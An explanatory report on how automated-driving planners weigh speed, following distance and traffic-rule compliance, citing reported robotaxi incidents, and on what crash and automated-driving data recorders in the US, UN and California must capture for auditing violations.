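# Auditing how automated vehicles trade speed, following distance and rule compliance from their logs

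## What a driving planner trades off, and when breaking a rule is for convenience

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without continuous human supervision. Driverless taxis use one. Driver assistance also steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it and remains the driver. This changes who is responsible for a traffic violation and what the vehicle has to record. In both cases, software called the planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed.

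The planner weighs progress against safety margins, comfort and traffic law many times a second, and the vehicle and its operator keep records of what it did. An auditor uses those records to work out how fast the vehicle went, how closely it followed others, which rules it broke and why. The reason is the hardest to establish, because a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child can leave nearly the same record of position and speed as one that crosses it to save eight seconds. Whether a regulator could tell the two apart depends first on what leads a planner to cross a line.

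### From a scene to a path

The planner receives a list of objects that perception software detects from camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data, along with lanes, stop lines and speed limits from a stored map and a route that gives the turns to take. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) describes the next steps in general terms. The planner predicts what other road users will do, works out a trajectory for roughly the next ten seconds and converts it into steering, braking and acceleration. Some requirements are hard constraints, which no chosen path may break, while others are penalties that the planner tries to keep low.

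*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner tested in simulation. The planner starts from six crude actions, which combine speeding up or braking with steering left, right or straight on. It applies all six, then all six again from each resulting position, and after five rounds it has 6⁵ = 7,776 candidate paths. It scores them all, refines the best by continuous optimisation, drives the first part of that path and starts over, seven to ten times a second.

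The trade-offs sit in the scoring. A cost function is a formula that scores candidate paths by weighted terms, and a simple one looks like this:

J = a·T + b·C + c·G + d·R

T is the progress lost, in seconds. C measures how harshly the car brakes and turns. G is the shortfall in time headway, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the car's speed. R is the time spent in breach of a traffic rule. The letters a to d are weights that the developer sets by hand or fits to data. The planner chooses the path with the lowest J.

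As an example with invented numbers, suppose a van has stopped in the lane beside a solid centre line, the oncoming lane is clear, and the planner looks ten seconds ahead. Waiting loses 10 seconds and breaks no rule. Passing loses 2 seconds and puts the car over the line for 4. Assume both options are equal on comfort and gap, and set a to 1. If d is 1, the penalty is 10 for waiting and 2 + 4 = 6 for passing, so the car passes. If d is 3, the penalty for passing rises to 14 and the car waits. The two options tie at d = 2, where the developer has in effect treated each second across the line as equal to two seconds of the passengers' time. The car can therefore cross a solid line even if no programmer wrote an instruction to do so.

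A penalty's effect depends on how it grows with the size of the violation, as well as on its weight. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) describe a research planner, built at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, that squares each violation before weighting it. Exceeding the limit by 5 metres per second is then penalised twenty-five times as heavily as exceeding it by 1, and a very small excess is barely penalised. They chose squares because the solver ran more reliably that way, and they accept the weak penalty on small violations. On 150 recorded traffic scenes, their planner almost exactly matched a replay of the human drive on average across sixteen safety and regulatory rules, but its speed-limit compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower, mainly in scenes where it departed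 furthest from what the human had done. The squared penalty may be only part of the reason, but a penalty chosen for numerical stability could let a car drift slightly over the limit.

### Ranking rules instead of pricing them

Developers can rank rules instead of deciding how much saved time would justify running a red light. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy set out this approach in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that gives a path a violation score, with zero for full compliance, and the rulebook puts the rules in order of priority. One path counts as at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher one. When the order is complete, the planner compares paths on the top rule first and uses a lower rule only if the paths tie on every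 rule above it. Saving time, however much, then cannot justify breaking a rule that ranks above it.

The scores still need to reflect how badly a rule is broken, because a pass-or-fail speed rule scores one second at 46 km/h in a 45 km/h zone the same as ten minutes at 80 km/h. Censi and colleagues therefore count the time spent above the limit. A stricter version multiplies that time by the peak excess speed, so that a car with good reason to speed does so briefly and only slightly.

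Only some of a planner's rules come from traffic law. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists "reach the goal" as a rule alongside the speed limit, which affects how the car handles the van. Censi and colleagues work through a similar case, with an obstacle in the road and four rules: do not get blocked, stay in lane, keep clear of the obstacle, and take a short path. They rank avoiding blockage first, so stopping behind the obstacle is the worst option however the other rules are ranked. The order of lane-keeping and clearance determines only whether the car passes close to the obstacle within its lane or crosses the boundary to leave more room. A strict ranking can therefore put progress above staying in lane, just as a low weight on lane-keeping can, but its advantage is that an outsider could see that choice by reading the ranking.

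Veer and colleagues note that planning with N ranked rules can require solving 2ᴺ optimisation problems in the worst case. To avoid this, they use a weighted sum whose weights on passing each rule grow steeply enough that every rule outweighs all the lower ones together. With three rules and their chosen base of 2.01, the weights are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, so a path that keeps only the top rule scores higher than one that keeps only the other two.

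Hajieghrary and colleagues use a looser version. They sort nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort, efficiency) with weights orders of magnitude apart. They state that a large enough gain in a low tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one, and they call the result a priority bias. Although the design puts safety first, following distance sits in the lowest tier, below comfort, so short of a collision risk the planner has more reason to let the gap shrink than to brake hard.

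A learned policy has no such list. It maps the scene directly to a path, after training on recorded human driving or by trial and error. If the humans in the training data rolled through stop signs, the policy may well do the same, and there is no stop-sign weight to inspect. Hajieghrary and colleagues observe that learned planners expose little rule-by-rule structure, so the evidence of what they favour is their behaviour and internal logs. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, object that such a system cannot justify its actions, which becomes a practical problem when someone disputes liability. They describe a hybrid in which hand-written rules constrain a learned component. An auditor can read those rules but not the learned component's preferences among the options they allow.

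### Small violations with ordinary benefits

Most of a planner's trade-offs are mundane. For example, driving at 40 mph in a 35 mph zone saves about 26 seconds over two miles. Human drivers do this all the time, but D'Amato and colleagues say bluntly that the traffic code offers no justification for exceeding an absolute limit.

The rules on following distance are less clear. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model text on which American states base their traffic laws, requires only a distance that is "reasonable and prudent", so the developer has to pick the number. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a two-second headway is 60 metres, and in dense traffic a car that always keeps that distance may never manage to merge. D'Amato and colleagues propose three nested boundaries around the vehicle. Other road users inside the outermost boundary may force the car into an uncomfortable manoeuvre, and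 a developer can tune this boundary to suit the style of the brand. The middle one marks the least distance that satisfies the duty of care to others. The innermost marks contact plus a margin for sensor error. A car can give up comfort distance to merge without breaking a rule, but it breaks one if it goes below the duty-of-care distance, even though no statute gives a figure for either.

Veer and colleagues mention a formal version of the stop-sign rule, which requires a car to halt before the sign for at least one second and then drive on. Rolling through at walking pace saves a few seconds and spares the passengers some braking, so the time and comfort terms of the cost function both favour it. At an empty crossing the gap term has no effect, so only the weight on the rule itself makes the car stop.

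Whether an ADS may cross into the opposing lane to pass the stopped van depends on the wording of the local traffic code. Where the code forbids crossing except to avoid a hazard or obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would let an ADS treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go round it when that is reasonably safe. The manoeuvre then complies with the code, though it would be a violation under a stricter one. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) names this dependence on scenario and jurisdiction as a main reason compliance is hard to automate.

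### Convenience and its rivals

Rule-breaking for convenience is a violation that the system chose, or that its developer designed it to allow, for progress or comfort when a safe lawful alternative existed. It can happen without ill will, for example when a planner gives the rule a weight of 1 and a weight of 3 would have kept the car behind a van. But neither the alternative nor the reason for the violation is something that happened on the road, and any given violation has other possible explanations.

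Safety sometimes makes it necessary to break a traffic rule. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car going too fast to stop before an obstacle should cross a double solid line if the space beyond it is clear. The necessity defence in American law leads to the same result. D'Amato and colleagues take its conditions from Florida's jury instructions, which require that the defendant faced a real and imminent danger of significant harm, did not intentionally cause it, had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence, and avoided a harm that outweighed the harm done. They conclude that an ADS may break a traffic rule only to avoid or soften an imminent collision, and only if no lawful path would avoid the collision, the system predicts greater harm from compliance, and it breaches no duty of care to anyone else. Breaking a rule to pass a parked van and save time doesn't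 meet the first condition, because no collision is imminent.

The condition about causing the danger is awkward to apply when a car speeds towards a blind junction and then has to swerve over the line, because the emergency is real but the car created it. D'Amato and colleagues say the car should still swerve, even if the defence later fails in court. An auditor who looks only at the swerve would judge it necessary and miss that the car sped on the approach for convenience. Ranking the rules creates a similar risk. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that a rule hierarchy lets a developer explain a violation afterwards as obedience to a higher rule. That explanation is much more convincing if the hierarchy was recorded beforehand.

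In May 2026 a Waymo robotaxi in Dallas entered a busy intersection against a red light. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* reports that, according to the company, the signal looked "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane. If so, the cause may have been a perception error, in which the planner gave red lights the highest priority but had none in its list of objects. The dash-camera video cannot confirm or refute that.

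If a city lowers a road's speed limit from 45 mph to 35, a car that still drives at 45 because its map has the old limit is breaking the law, but its own compliance score stays perfect.

Instructions from a human can send a car somewhere it would not otherwise go. They may come from a police officer or through remote assistance, which is advice or information that a person away from the vehicle gives to the ADS. On 20 November 2026, a Waymo met police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* gives two accounts of what followed. The station says the car drove through the tape and got stuck, and Waymo's support staff guided it out remotely. Waymo says the tape came loose and fell, and the car inched forward, stopped when an officer signalled, and backed away after the officer had contacted support. In both accounts a remote human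 had a part in the car's exit, so the reversing, at least, may not reflect the planner's priorities.

A developer may deliberately design the planner to drive a few miles per hour over the limit. If the aim is shorter trips, the planner is breaking the rule for convenience. If the developer believes that keeping pace with faster traffic is safer, the question is whether that private belief is a good enough reason. Some design choices, like the squared penalty at Torc, may have been made without traffic law in mind.

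Real incidents often fit several of these explanations. On 6 November 2026, highway patrol cars were slowing traffic on a Bay Area freeway so that officers could clear debris, and a driverless Waymo tried to get past them. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers blocked it with their vehicles and that it then stayed back. The software may have failed to recognise a weaving patrol car as an order, or it may have registered only slow vehicles with an open lane beside them and tried to pass because of its ordinary preference for progress. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, thinks the software could not interpret a novel situation. Waymo's recall that month, over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, fits his reading but does not rule out the other, because misreading a roadblock does not by itself explain why a planner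 would try to overtake it. Choosing between such explanations takes tests on the recorded scene, such as rerunning the software with one thing changed.

### California's yardstick

California's licensing rules distinguish breaking a traffic rule when necessary for safety from breaking it for any other reason. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer that applies for a permit to deploy vehicles for public service, as opposed to testing them, must certify that its ADS is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the vehicle's occupants or other road users. The department kept this clause from its earlier rules in a revision that went through three rounds of comment between April 2025 and February 2026. The certification doesn't cover driver assistance, because the definition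 of an autonomous vehicle excludes systems that need a human to monitor them.

The exception does not include progress, comfort or traffic flow as grounds, so a planner may pass the van to save time only if the underlying traffic rule already allows it. Elsewhere, the same text makes this distinction explicit for driverless heavy trucks, which may take an alternate route when safety requires them to keep moving, but not for a commercial reason.

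The word "enhance" is looser than Florida's necessity defence, which requires imminent harm. A manufacturer in California could argue that matching the speed of surrounding traffic enhances safety even when no collision is imminent, and the clause contains no number or time limit to settle the matter. The clause also concerns design, so a single illegal turn does not show that the certificate was false, since any of the rival explanations might account for it. The manufacturer must also certify that it has processes for continually updating its maps, which at least makes it responsible for stale map data.

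California handles individual violations separately. When a driverless Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno in 2025, the officers could not cite anyone because citations went to a licensed human. Police may issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer from 1 July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Waymo had told the paper that its system "is designed to respect the rules of the road", which is a claim about design, like the certificate.

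### Should these vehicles ever break the rules?

Hardly anyone argues that a car should obey a solid line if doing so means a collision, but people disagree about lesser violations. The argument for allowing some is that a perfectly obedient car can be a hazard or an obstacle among drivers who are not. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), a law-review post from the early years of road testing, gives speeding up to merge into a narrow space as an example of an accepted norm. It claims that cars which ignored such norms in tests caused more crashes because other drivers did not expect strict adherence. Reed and colleagues cite a firmer figure from the researcher Noah Goodall, who found in a comparison published in 2021 that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind. Goodall suspected that the way they stopped, and stayed stopped, at intersections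 contributed. This evidence supports driving predictably but only weakly supports breaking rules, because a car can often stop more predictably while still obeying the law.

The Law Commission of England and Wales put the question to the public in 2018 and received 178 responses, which Reed and colleagues analyse. Supporters of some speeding wanted an automated car to be able to exceed the limit to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrived, to slow gently into a lower limit instead of braking sharply, or to match the traffic around it. Some would have allowed this for only five or ten seconds. None wanted the car to go markedly faster than the limit, and respondents would not support speeding just because a passenger asked. Opponents said that a car should not begin a manoeuvre that requires speeding. They also said that tolerances for human drivers exist because speedometers used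 to be inaccurate and drivers' attention lapses, and that any tolerance would in practice become the new limit.

That last objection is stronger for software than for people. If a planner's objective favors speed and doesn't penalize the first 5 mph over the limit, the planner will tend to use that allowance wherever the road permits, on every trip, across a whole fleet.

A majority would have allowed the vehicle to mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would have allowed it to let an emergency vehicle through. About a third would have allowed it just to keep traffic moving. That counts as convenience under the definition above, though it is as much for other people as for the passenger.

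Reed and colleagues argue that legislators should set any tolerances through an "ethical goal function", a published formula for what the car should optimise and how much each goal counts. Citizens would help draw it up, and it could be revised. Reed and colleagues say that if manufacturers set the tolerances, behaviour would vary by brand and might not match what the public values. They also reject letting passengers choose with a dial. The developers they spoke to wanted guidance too. Censi and colleagues, who worked for a developer, likewise thought that national regulation should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules, after public debate.

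D'Amato and colleagues want public control as well but see no need for new law. In their scheme, an ADS obeys every explicit rule unless a collision is imminent, and uses judgement only where a rule's wording calls for it. A developer who thinks a rule impedes traffic without making anyone safer should raise it with the regulator. They add that if automated vehicles reliably obey the traffic code, governments can change how the vehicles drive by changing the code, a degree of control no government has ever had over human drivers.

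The two schemes give different results for a car doing 38 in a 35 zone with no emergency. Under D'Amato and colleagues' scheme it is a breach, and a speed trace and a correct map are nearly enough to prove it. Under a goal function, 38 might be the right speed, and an auditor would have to recompute the function's value from whatever the car had sensed at the time. Reed and colleagues conceded in 2021 that no legislature had written such a function. Until one does, the explicit rule is the better standard for judging a log, because the auditor does not have to accept the developer's own weights to decide what was justified.

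## What the law makes vehicles record

A speed trace and a correct map can nearly prove that a car did 38 in a 35 zone, but only if someone kept the trace. The law provides for two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder (EDR) keeps a few seconds of vehicle data, such as speed and braking, from around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs when the automated system was in control, along with selected events while it drove. Both hold far less than the operator log, which is the sensor, software and fleet data that a developer keeps for its own use. But they are useful to a regulator because the rules fix their minimum content in advance, so a company can't decide after an incident what its vehicle should have been recording.

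### The crash recorder

An EDR usually sits in the module that fires the air bags. While the car is moving, the module writes speed, pedal positions and other readings to a temporary buffer, overwriting the oldest ones. If its sensors register a crash, it copies the buffer to permanent memory, using power from a capacitor in case the impact has cut off the battery. Readings that were already overwritten are lost, and so are all readings from a trip on which the sensors registered no crash.

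The American standard is Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations, written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It applies only if a manufacturer chooses to fit an event data recorder (EDR). NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles of model year 2021 had a compliant one. The original standard required 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second. The 2024 rule raised that to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, so each measurement now yields 201 readings instead of 11. The change covers seven measurements. Every EDR must record speed, accelerator position and whether the brake is on. The other four (engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering angle) are covered only if the manufacturer chooses to record them.

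It will be years before most cars have the longer record. The 2024 rule set a deadline of September 2027, but manufacturers petitioned against it, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced the deadline with a phase-in. A quarter of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply in the production year that starts on 1 September 2028, then half, then three quarters, and all of them from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033. A new car that doesn't yet have to comply may lawfully keep 5 seconds of data at two samples a second.

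The 20-second figure comes from a study by Virginia Tech researchers for NHTSA. They examined crashes in a national database and found that a five-second record missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. They then timed manoeuvres in two naturalistic driving studies, which follow ordinary motorists in instrumented cars. Approaching and crossing an intersection took a median of 12.6 to 15.1 seconds, depending on the number of lanes, and up to 18.6 seconds at the 90th percentile. NHTSA says the longer window will capture rolling stops and red-light running that precede a crash.

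SAE International, the engineering society, objected that the additional seconds would almost always show "static operating conditions". General Motors, whose latest recorders already keep eight seconds, said eight was more than enough. They may be right about reconstructing an impact, but an auditor of traffic compliance wants the additional seconds because static operating conditions can include violations, such as driving at a steady 45 mph in a 35 mph zone.

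Europe uses *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), a common vehicle standard that governments agreed through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The document often cited as EU Regulation 2021/1215 is the same text, printed in the EU's Official Journal. According to NHTSA, Europe has required an event data recorder (EDR) in new types of car and van since July 2022 and in all new cars and vans since July 2024.

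Regulation 160 still requires only 5 seconds at two samples a second, but it covers many more measurements, including forward and sideways acceleration, turning rate, and the status of automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warning and several grades of automatic steering. A European crash record can therefore show whether driver assistance was steering or holding the speed in the last seconds before a crash. Part 563 requires none of these measurements. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major American crashes, told NHTSA that understanding crashes with driver assistance would take more data than the rule requires. NHTSA agreed that additional measurements might help but said they were outside the scope of the rule, because Congress had asked it only how long the recording should last.

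Five seconds is also short for judging how a human supervised the system. In May 2026 Britain's transport department gave the UN working group on recorders a timeline of a collision from an NTSB investigation. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, the first alert to the driver lasted 5 seconds, the second lasted 8, and the third was an instruction to put hands on the wheel. A five-second record of that collision would begin after the first alert had ended.

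The same working group chose a rate of ten samples a second for the next version of Regulation 160, although industry bodies objected to the burden. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 160* lists a draft of that version from April 2026. Britain has also proposed a single status field for the newer systems that steer and control speed under supervision, because the existing steering fields no longer match how regulators approve those systems.

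Limited storage is a weak reason to record less. NHTSA estimates that all seven measurements would need about 1.33 kilobytes of extra memory per crash, and that the upgrade would cost $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. Manufacturers think this is too low. General Motors said that its record of 46 pre-crash measurements would grow from roughly 720 bytes to 8,260 if all were sampled at the new rate, and suppliers said they would need larger capacitors to finish writing the data after a power failure. Even so, 8,260 bytes is about as much as a few pages of plain text. The larger obstacle may be that the American standard is voluntary. Manufacturers warned that they might switch off the EDR function in some models if the deadline came too soon, and NHTSA gave that risk as one reason for the delay.

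### What sets it off

Under UNECE's rule, an event data recorder (EDR) must save its buffer when the car's lengthwise or sideways speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It must also do so when a single-use restraint such as an air bag fires, or when a system outside the cabin deploys to protect a pedestrian or cyclist.

The speed test requires an average deceleration of about 14.8 metres per second squared, or 1.5 g. A car braking as hard as its tyres allow on a dry road decelerates at roughly 1 g, which reduces its speed by about 5 km/h in the same 150 milliseconds. Even an emergency stop will therefore not reach the threshold, though hitting a kerb hard might.

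The American definition of an event is similar. Part 563, as reprinted on CustomsMobile, defines it as a crash "or other physical occurrence" that reaches the trigger threshold or deploys a non-reversible restraint. Some commenters asked NHTSA to revise the threshold to include crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, who may be too light to change a car's speed much, but the 2024 rule changed only the recording duration and sampling rate.

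Europe may come to require EDRs to save data from some near-collisions, which no EDR has to do now. In January 2026 the European Commission, Germany and the research company TRL sent the UN group a paper on how long an EDR should record when automatic emergency braking triggers it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) says that the February session left those recording intervals unresolved. Even with this trigger, an EDR would save a near-collision only if the vehicle braked hard.

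Both EDR standards are also written for human drivers. The American and UN texts define the throttle reading as the acceleration the driver requests, measured at the accelerator pedal, and the UN text defines the brake reading by whether someone has pressed the brake pedal. Nobody presses either pedal in a driverless taxi, so the throttle reading could be zero while the car speeds up, unless the manufacturer records the software's commands in those fields. The speed data are still usable, and so are the acceleration data that Regulation 160 requires.

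### Why a crash record alone cannot show speeding

Regulation 160 excludes the vehicle identification number, the location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event from the record. Suppose a record shows a car holding 58 km/h for the five seconds before a collision. The standard requires that reading to be accurate to within 1 km/h, but the record includes neither the speed limit nor the location an auditor would need to look it up. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the car was driving legally in a 60 km/h zone or speeding in a 50 km/h zone. The auditor might also need the time, for example if the limit drops to 30 km/h during school hours.

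An investigator at a fresh crash scene can supply the information the record lacks. NHTSA expects the new 20-second record to capture the whole of a stop sign or red light violation when investigators supplement it with information about the road and its traffic controls. Once the file is separated from the scene, that information is missing again. A European EDR can store at least three events, and the only thing in the record that dates an older one is a count of how many times the vehicle had been switched on. If the count was 4,212 at the crash and 4,215 at the download, the crash happened three starts earlier, which could mean that morning or the previous month.

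The timestamps in the record are also imprecise. Both standards allow the sample labelled one second before impact to come from any time between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact itself. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car's position is therefore uncertain by up to 16 metres, enough that it could have been on either side of a stop line. Recording ten samples a second will help investigators put the readings in order, but NHTSA acknowledges that true synchronisation across the vehicle's network may not be possible.

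Neither standard requires vehicles to record the distance to the vehicle in front, so nobody can calculate time headway from the mandatory data. Regulation 160 covers whether adaptive cruise control was on, but not the gap it kept. An investigator can sometimes reconstruct the approximate final gap in a rear-end crash from the speeds and the point of impact.

EDR files also couldn't show how often a model of car breaks traffic rules, even if they included more measurements, because they come from crashes. If one in ten crash files from a model shows a rolling stop, a regulator still doesn't know whether that model rolls through one stop sign in ten or one in ten thousand, because uneventful crossings produce no file.

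### Recorders for automated driving

The main purpose of a DSSAD is to establish who was driving. According to NHTSA, an EDR stores a time series for reconstructing a crash, while a DSSAD stores timestamped flags that separate human from machine operation. The flags matter for liability, and they also give a compliance auditor a timestamped record even when there has been no crash, which no EDR provides.

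UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, introduced the recorder for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive by themselves on motorway-type roads while a human stays available to take over. The recorder makes an entry when the system turns on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum-risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision. Each entry has a date, a time and, where it applies, a reason. A change of control might appear as "deactivated, driver steered". The recorder does not store a speed trace or a picture of the road.

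China has made a recorder of this kind the subject of a mandatory national standard, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

A much broader UN text covers automated driving systems in general. It has two versions, a UN regulation and a global technical regulation, because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that negotiators in Shanghai worked through the recorder's definitions and recording intervals in February 2026. The UN's working party on automated vehicles had adopted both drafts by March, with some wording still in square brackets, and its parent body scheduled a vote for June.

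As of the spring, the drafts described a recorder with two layers. The first is a list of timestamped entries for events such as a feature switching on or off, the vehicle leaving the conditions its developer designed the system for, or the system falling back to a safe stop. The second is a time series of vehicle dynamics and sensor information, saved around triggering events such as collisions. The working group had also agreed on what counts as a "detected object". A record of the objects the software had detected could help an auditor distinguish a perception error, like the dimmed red light that Waymo blamed in Dallas, from a deliberate choice. If the record included their distances, it would also give the gap to the car ahead.

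Under a correction of 16 April 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafts also require visual images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. An image can show a stop sign, the colour of a signal or a solid line, none of which appears in a list of speeds. The images from after the trigger would also help show whether the car stopped and stayed put after hitting someone.

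US federal law has no equivalent. The vehicular technology branch of the engineering body IEEE urged NHTSA to adopt the IEEE's DSSAD standard, 1616.1, along with the EDR rule. NHTSA declined, saying its proposal had not covered the standard. The agency takes part in the UN talks. If the United States votes for a global technical regulation that includes a DSSAD, NHTSA must start a rulemaking to consider the regulation but need not adopt it. For now, NHTSA treats the EDR and the DSSAD as separate systems on separate regulatory tracks.

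The UN group hasn't yet decided what kind of EDR an automated vehicle should have. In February it deferred the question until it had studied the overlap with the DSSAD, and the subject was on the agenda again for a meeting in Berlin on 6 to 8 October 2026.

### California's thirty seconds

California was the first American regulator to require a data recorder for automated driving, and it did so through its deployment permits. To obtain one, a manufacturer must certify that its vehicles have an "autonomous technology data recorder", separate from any other recorder that the law requires. Under California DMV's order, the device captures sensor data for all vehicle functions that the ADS controls, for at least 30 seconds before a collision with another vehicle, a person or an object while the vehicle is in autonomous mode. The data must be in a read-only format, retrievable with a commercially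 available tool, and preserved for three years after the collision.

The trigger is wider than an EDR's because the clause sets no minimum severity. A robotaxi that brushes a cyclist's handlebar at walking pace has had a collision with a person, even though its speed barely changed. The record could also contain far more than an EDR's, since thirty seconds of camera, radar and lidar data would show the sign, the lane markings, the surrounding cars and the gaps between them.

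How much richer the record is depends on the manufacturer, because the clause specifies neither a sampling rate nor a list of measurements. The order's definition of the device is narrower than the certification. It covers "technical information about the status and operation" of the sensors, which a manufacturer could read as a log of whether each camera was working. The certification covers the sensor data themselves, and the two clauses together are more naturally read as requiring those data. Neither clause mentions how the planner used the data, including the candidate paths, their scores and the map it relied on. A DMV investigator with the full thirty seconds could see the car cross a solid line and what was in the road, but would still have to infer why it crossed.

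The requirement covers collisions while the vehicle is in autonomous mode, so, read literally, it excludes a crash one second after a human takes over. Timestamps from a DSSAD would at least show that the handover came before the crash. The table compares the recorders.

| Recorder | Vehicles | Trigger | Duration and rate | Main contents | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US EDR, original standard | Light vehicles, if fitted | Crash above a threshold, or air bag firing | 5 s before; 2 per second | Speed, accelerator, brake | Place, gap, images, assistance status |
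| US EDR, phased in 2028–2031 | Same | Same | 20 s before; 10 per second | Same | Same |
| UN Regulation 160 EDR | Cars and vans | Speed change over 8 km/h in 150 ms, restraint firing, or pedestrian protection deploying | 5 s before; 2 per second | Speed, pedals, steering, acceleration, assistance status | Place, date, time, gap, images |
| UN Regulation 157 DSSAD | Automated lane-keeping | System on or off, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, collision | Single timestamped entries | Type of event, reason, date and time | Speed trace, gap, images |
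| Draft UN DSSAD (spring 2026) | ADS | Similar entries, plus a time series at events such as collisions | Images from 7 s before to 7 s after | Control status, vehicle dynamics, sensor information, images | Continuous record of normal driving |
| California recorder | ADS with a deployment permit | Any collision in autonomous mode | At least 30 s before; no rate given | Sensor data for the functions the ADS controls | Planner's scores and reasons |

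### A rolled stop sign

A driverless car might come to a stop sign at an empty crossing, slow to 8 km/h and drive on without hitting anything or making anyone brake.

If a car drives through a stop sign without a collision, an American EDR keeps no record of it. New speed readings overwrite the old ones in the buffer within 5 seconds, or within 20 in a car that meets the new standard. A Regulation 160 EDR behaves the same way. The California recorder preserves data only from collisions, so it would save nothing either. Regulation 157 hardly applies, since it covers lane-keeping systems meant for roads without stop signs, but its recorder would have noted only that the system came on before the stop sign and went off after it. The draft UN recorder would do the same for a driverless taxi. Its log might show that the ADS was in control from 14:02 to 14:31, but not that the car reached a stop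 sign at 14:17 or how fast it went past.

Now suppose the car runs into the back of a van 10 seconds after passing the stop line. The five seconds of data required by Regulation 160 begin too late to cover the stop line, and so do the draft UN recorder's images, which go back only seven seconds. An American EDR built to the new standard records the whole approach, with the speed falling to 8 km/h and rising again without reaching zero. An investigator who knows where the stop line was can work back to it and show that the car never stopped. California's recorder should also have captured the sign itself. The crash, which may have had nothing to do with the violation, turns it from invisible to well documented.

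Every trigger in the table requires a collision, a forceful event or an emergency, except the DSSAD's routine entries, such as the system turning on or off. No trigger refers to a traffic rule. Most rule-breaking for convenience causes no harm, so recorders triggered by harm will miss nearly all of it. In such cases, the auditor is most likely to find evidence in the operator log or in footage from someone else's camera.

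The UN group has begun to discuss near misses for a second phase of the DSSAD. According to the March 2026 notes on GlobalAutoRegs, members first wanted the concept and its contribution to safety clarified. A near-miss trigger would record a car cutting in front of a cyclist, but not the case of the empty crossing or a fleet driving 4 mph over the limit on every clear road.

A recording trigger could be tied to a traffic rule. An ADS already compares its speed with the limit in its map, so it could record a timestamped flag of a few bytes whenever it exceeded that limit for more than a few seconds. The flag would miss violations caused by an outdated limit in the map, but it would catch those in which the software has the correct limit and selects a higher speed.

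### Who can read the data, and for how long

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an EDR belong to the vehicle's owner, or to the lessee if the vehicle is leased. No one else may access the data unless an exception in the Act applies. According to NHTSA, one exception allows retrieval for traffic-safety research if the researcher does not disclose the vehicle identification number or the owner's identity.

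Congress wrote the rule to protect private motorists' data from companies. It works as intended for cars with driver assistance, because the customer owns the car and the manufacturer needs a legal basis to read its recorder. But the operator of a robotaxi fleet often owns the vehicles, so the same rule gives the company control over the EDR data from its own crashes. A regulator then has to rely on the rule's exceptions or on its separate powers to demand information and reports.

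FindLaw's *Data retrieval tools* reproduces the US requirement that manufacturers make a tool for retrieving the recorded data commercially available within 90 days of a vehicle's first sale. This covers only the data that Part 563 requires, so auditors may need a manufacturer's cooperation to decode any driver-assistance readings it adds voluntarily. Regulation 160 leaves retrieval tools and methods to national or regional law, but manufacturers must give the approval authority instructions for retrieving the data. Retrieval rules for the draft UN DSSAD were still unsettled in May 2026, when the working group planned further guidance on what "readily accessible" should mean.

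Event recorders can overwrite the records of minor crashes. CustomsMobile's *Data capture* gives the American rule, which requires the recorder to lock the memory after an air-bag deployment so that no later event can erase it. The rule doesn't protect records of lesser crashes, and the recorder holds at most two of them. UNECE's rule locks the record when a restraint or a pedestrian-protection system deploys, and also after a frontal impact that changes the speed by more than 25 km/h in a car with no frontal air bag or similar device. Newer events normally overwrite unlocked ones, oldest first. The record of a low-speed bump, the more likely result of a rolling stop, can therefore be lost after a few more bumps. California's three-year rule is much stronger, because it applies to every collision.

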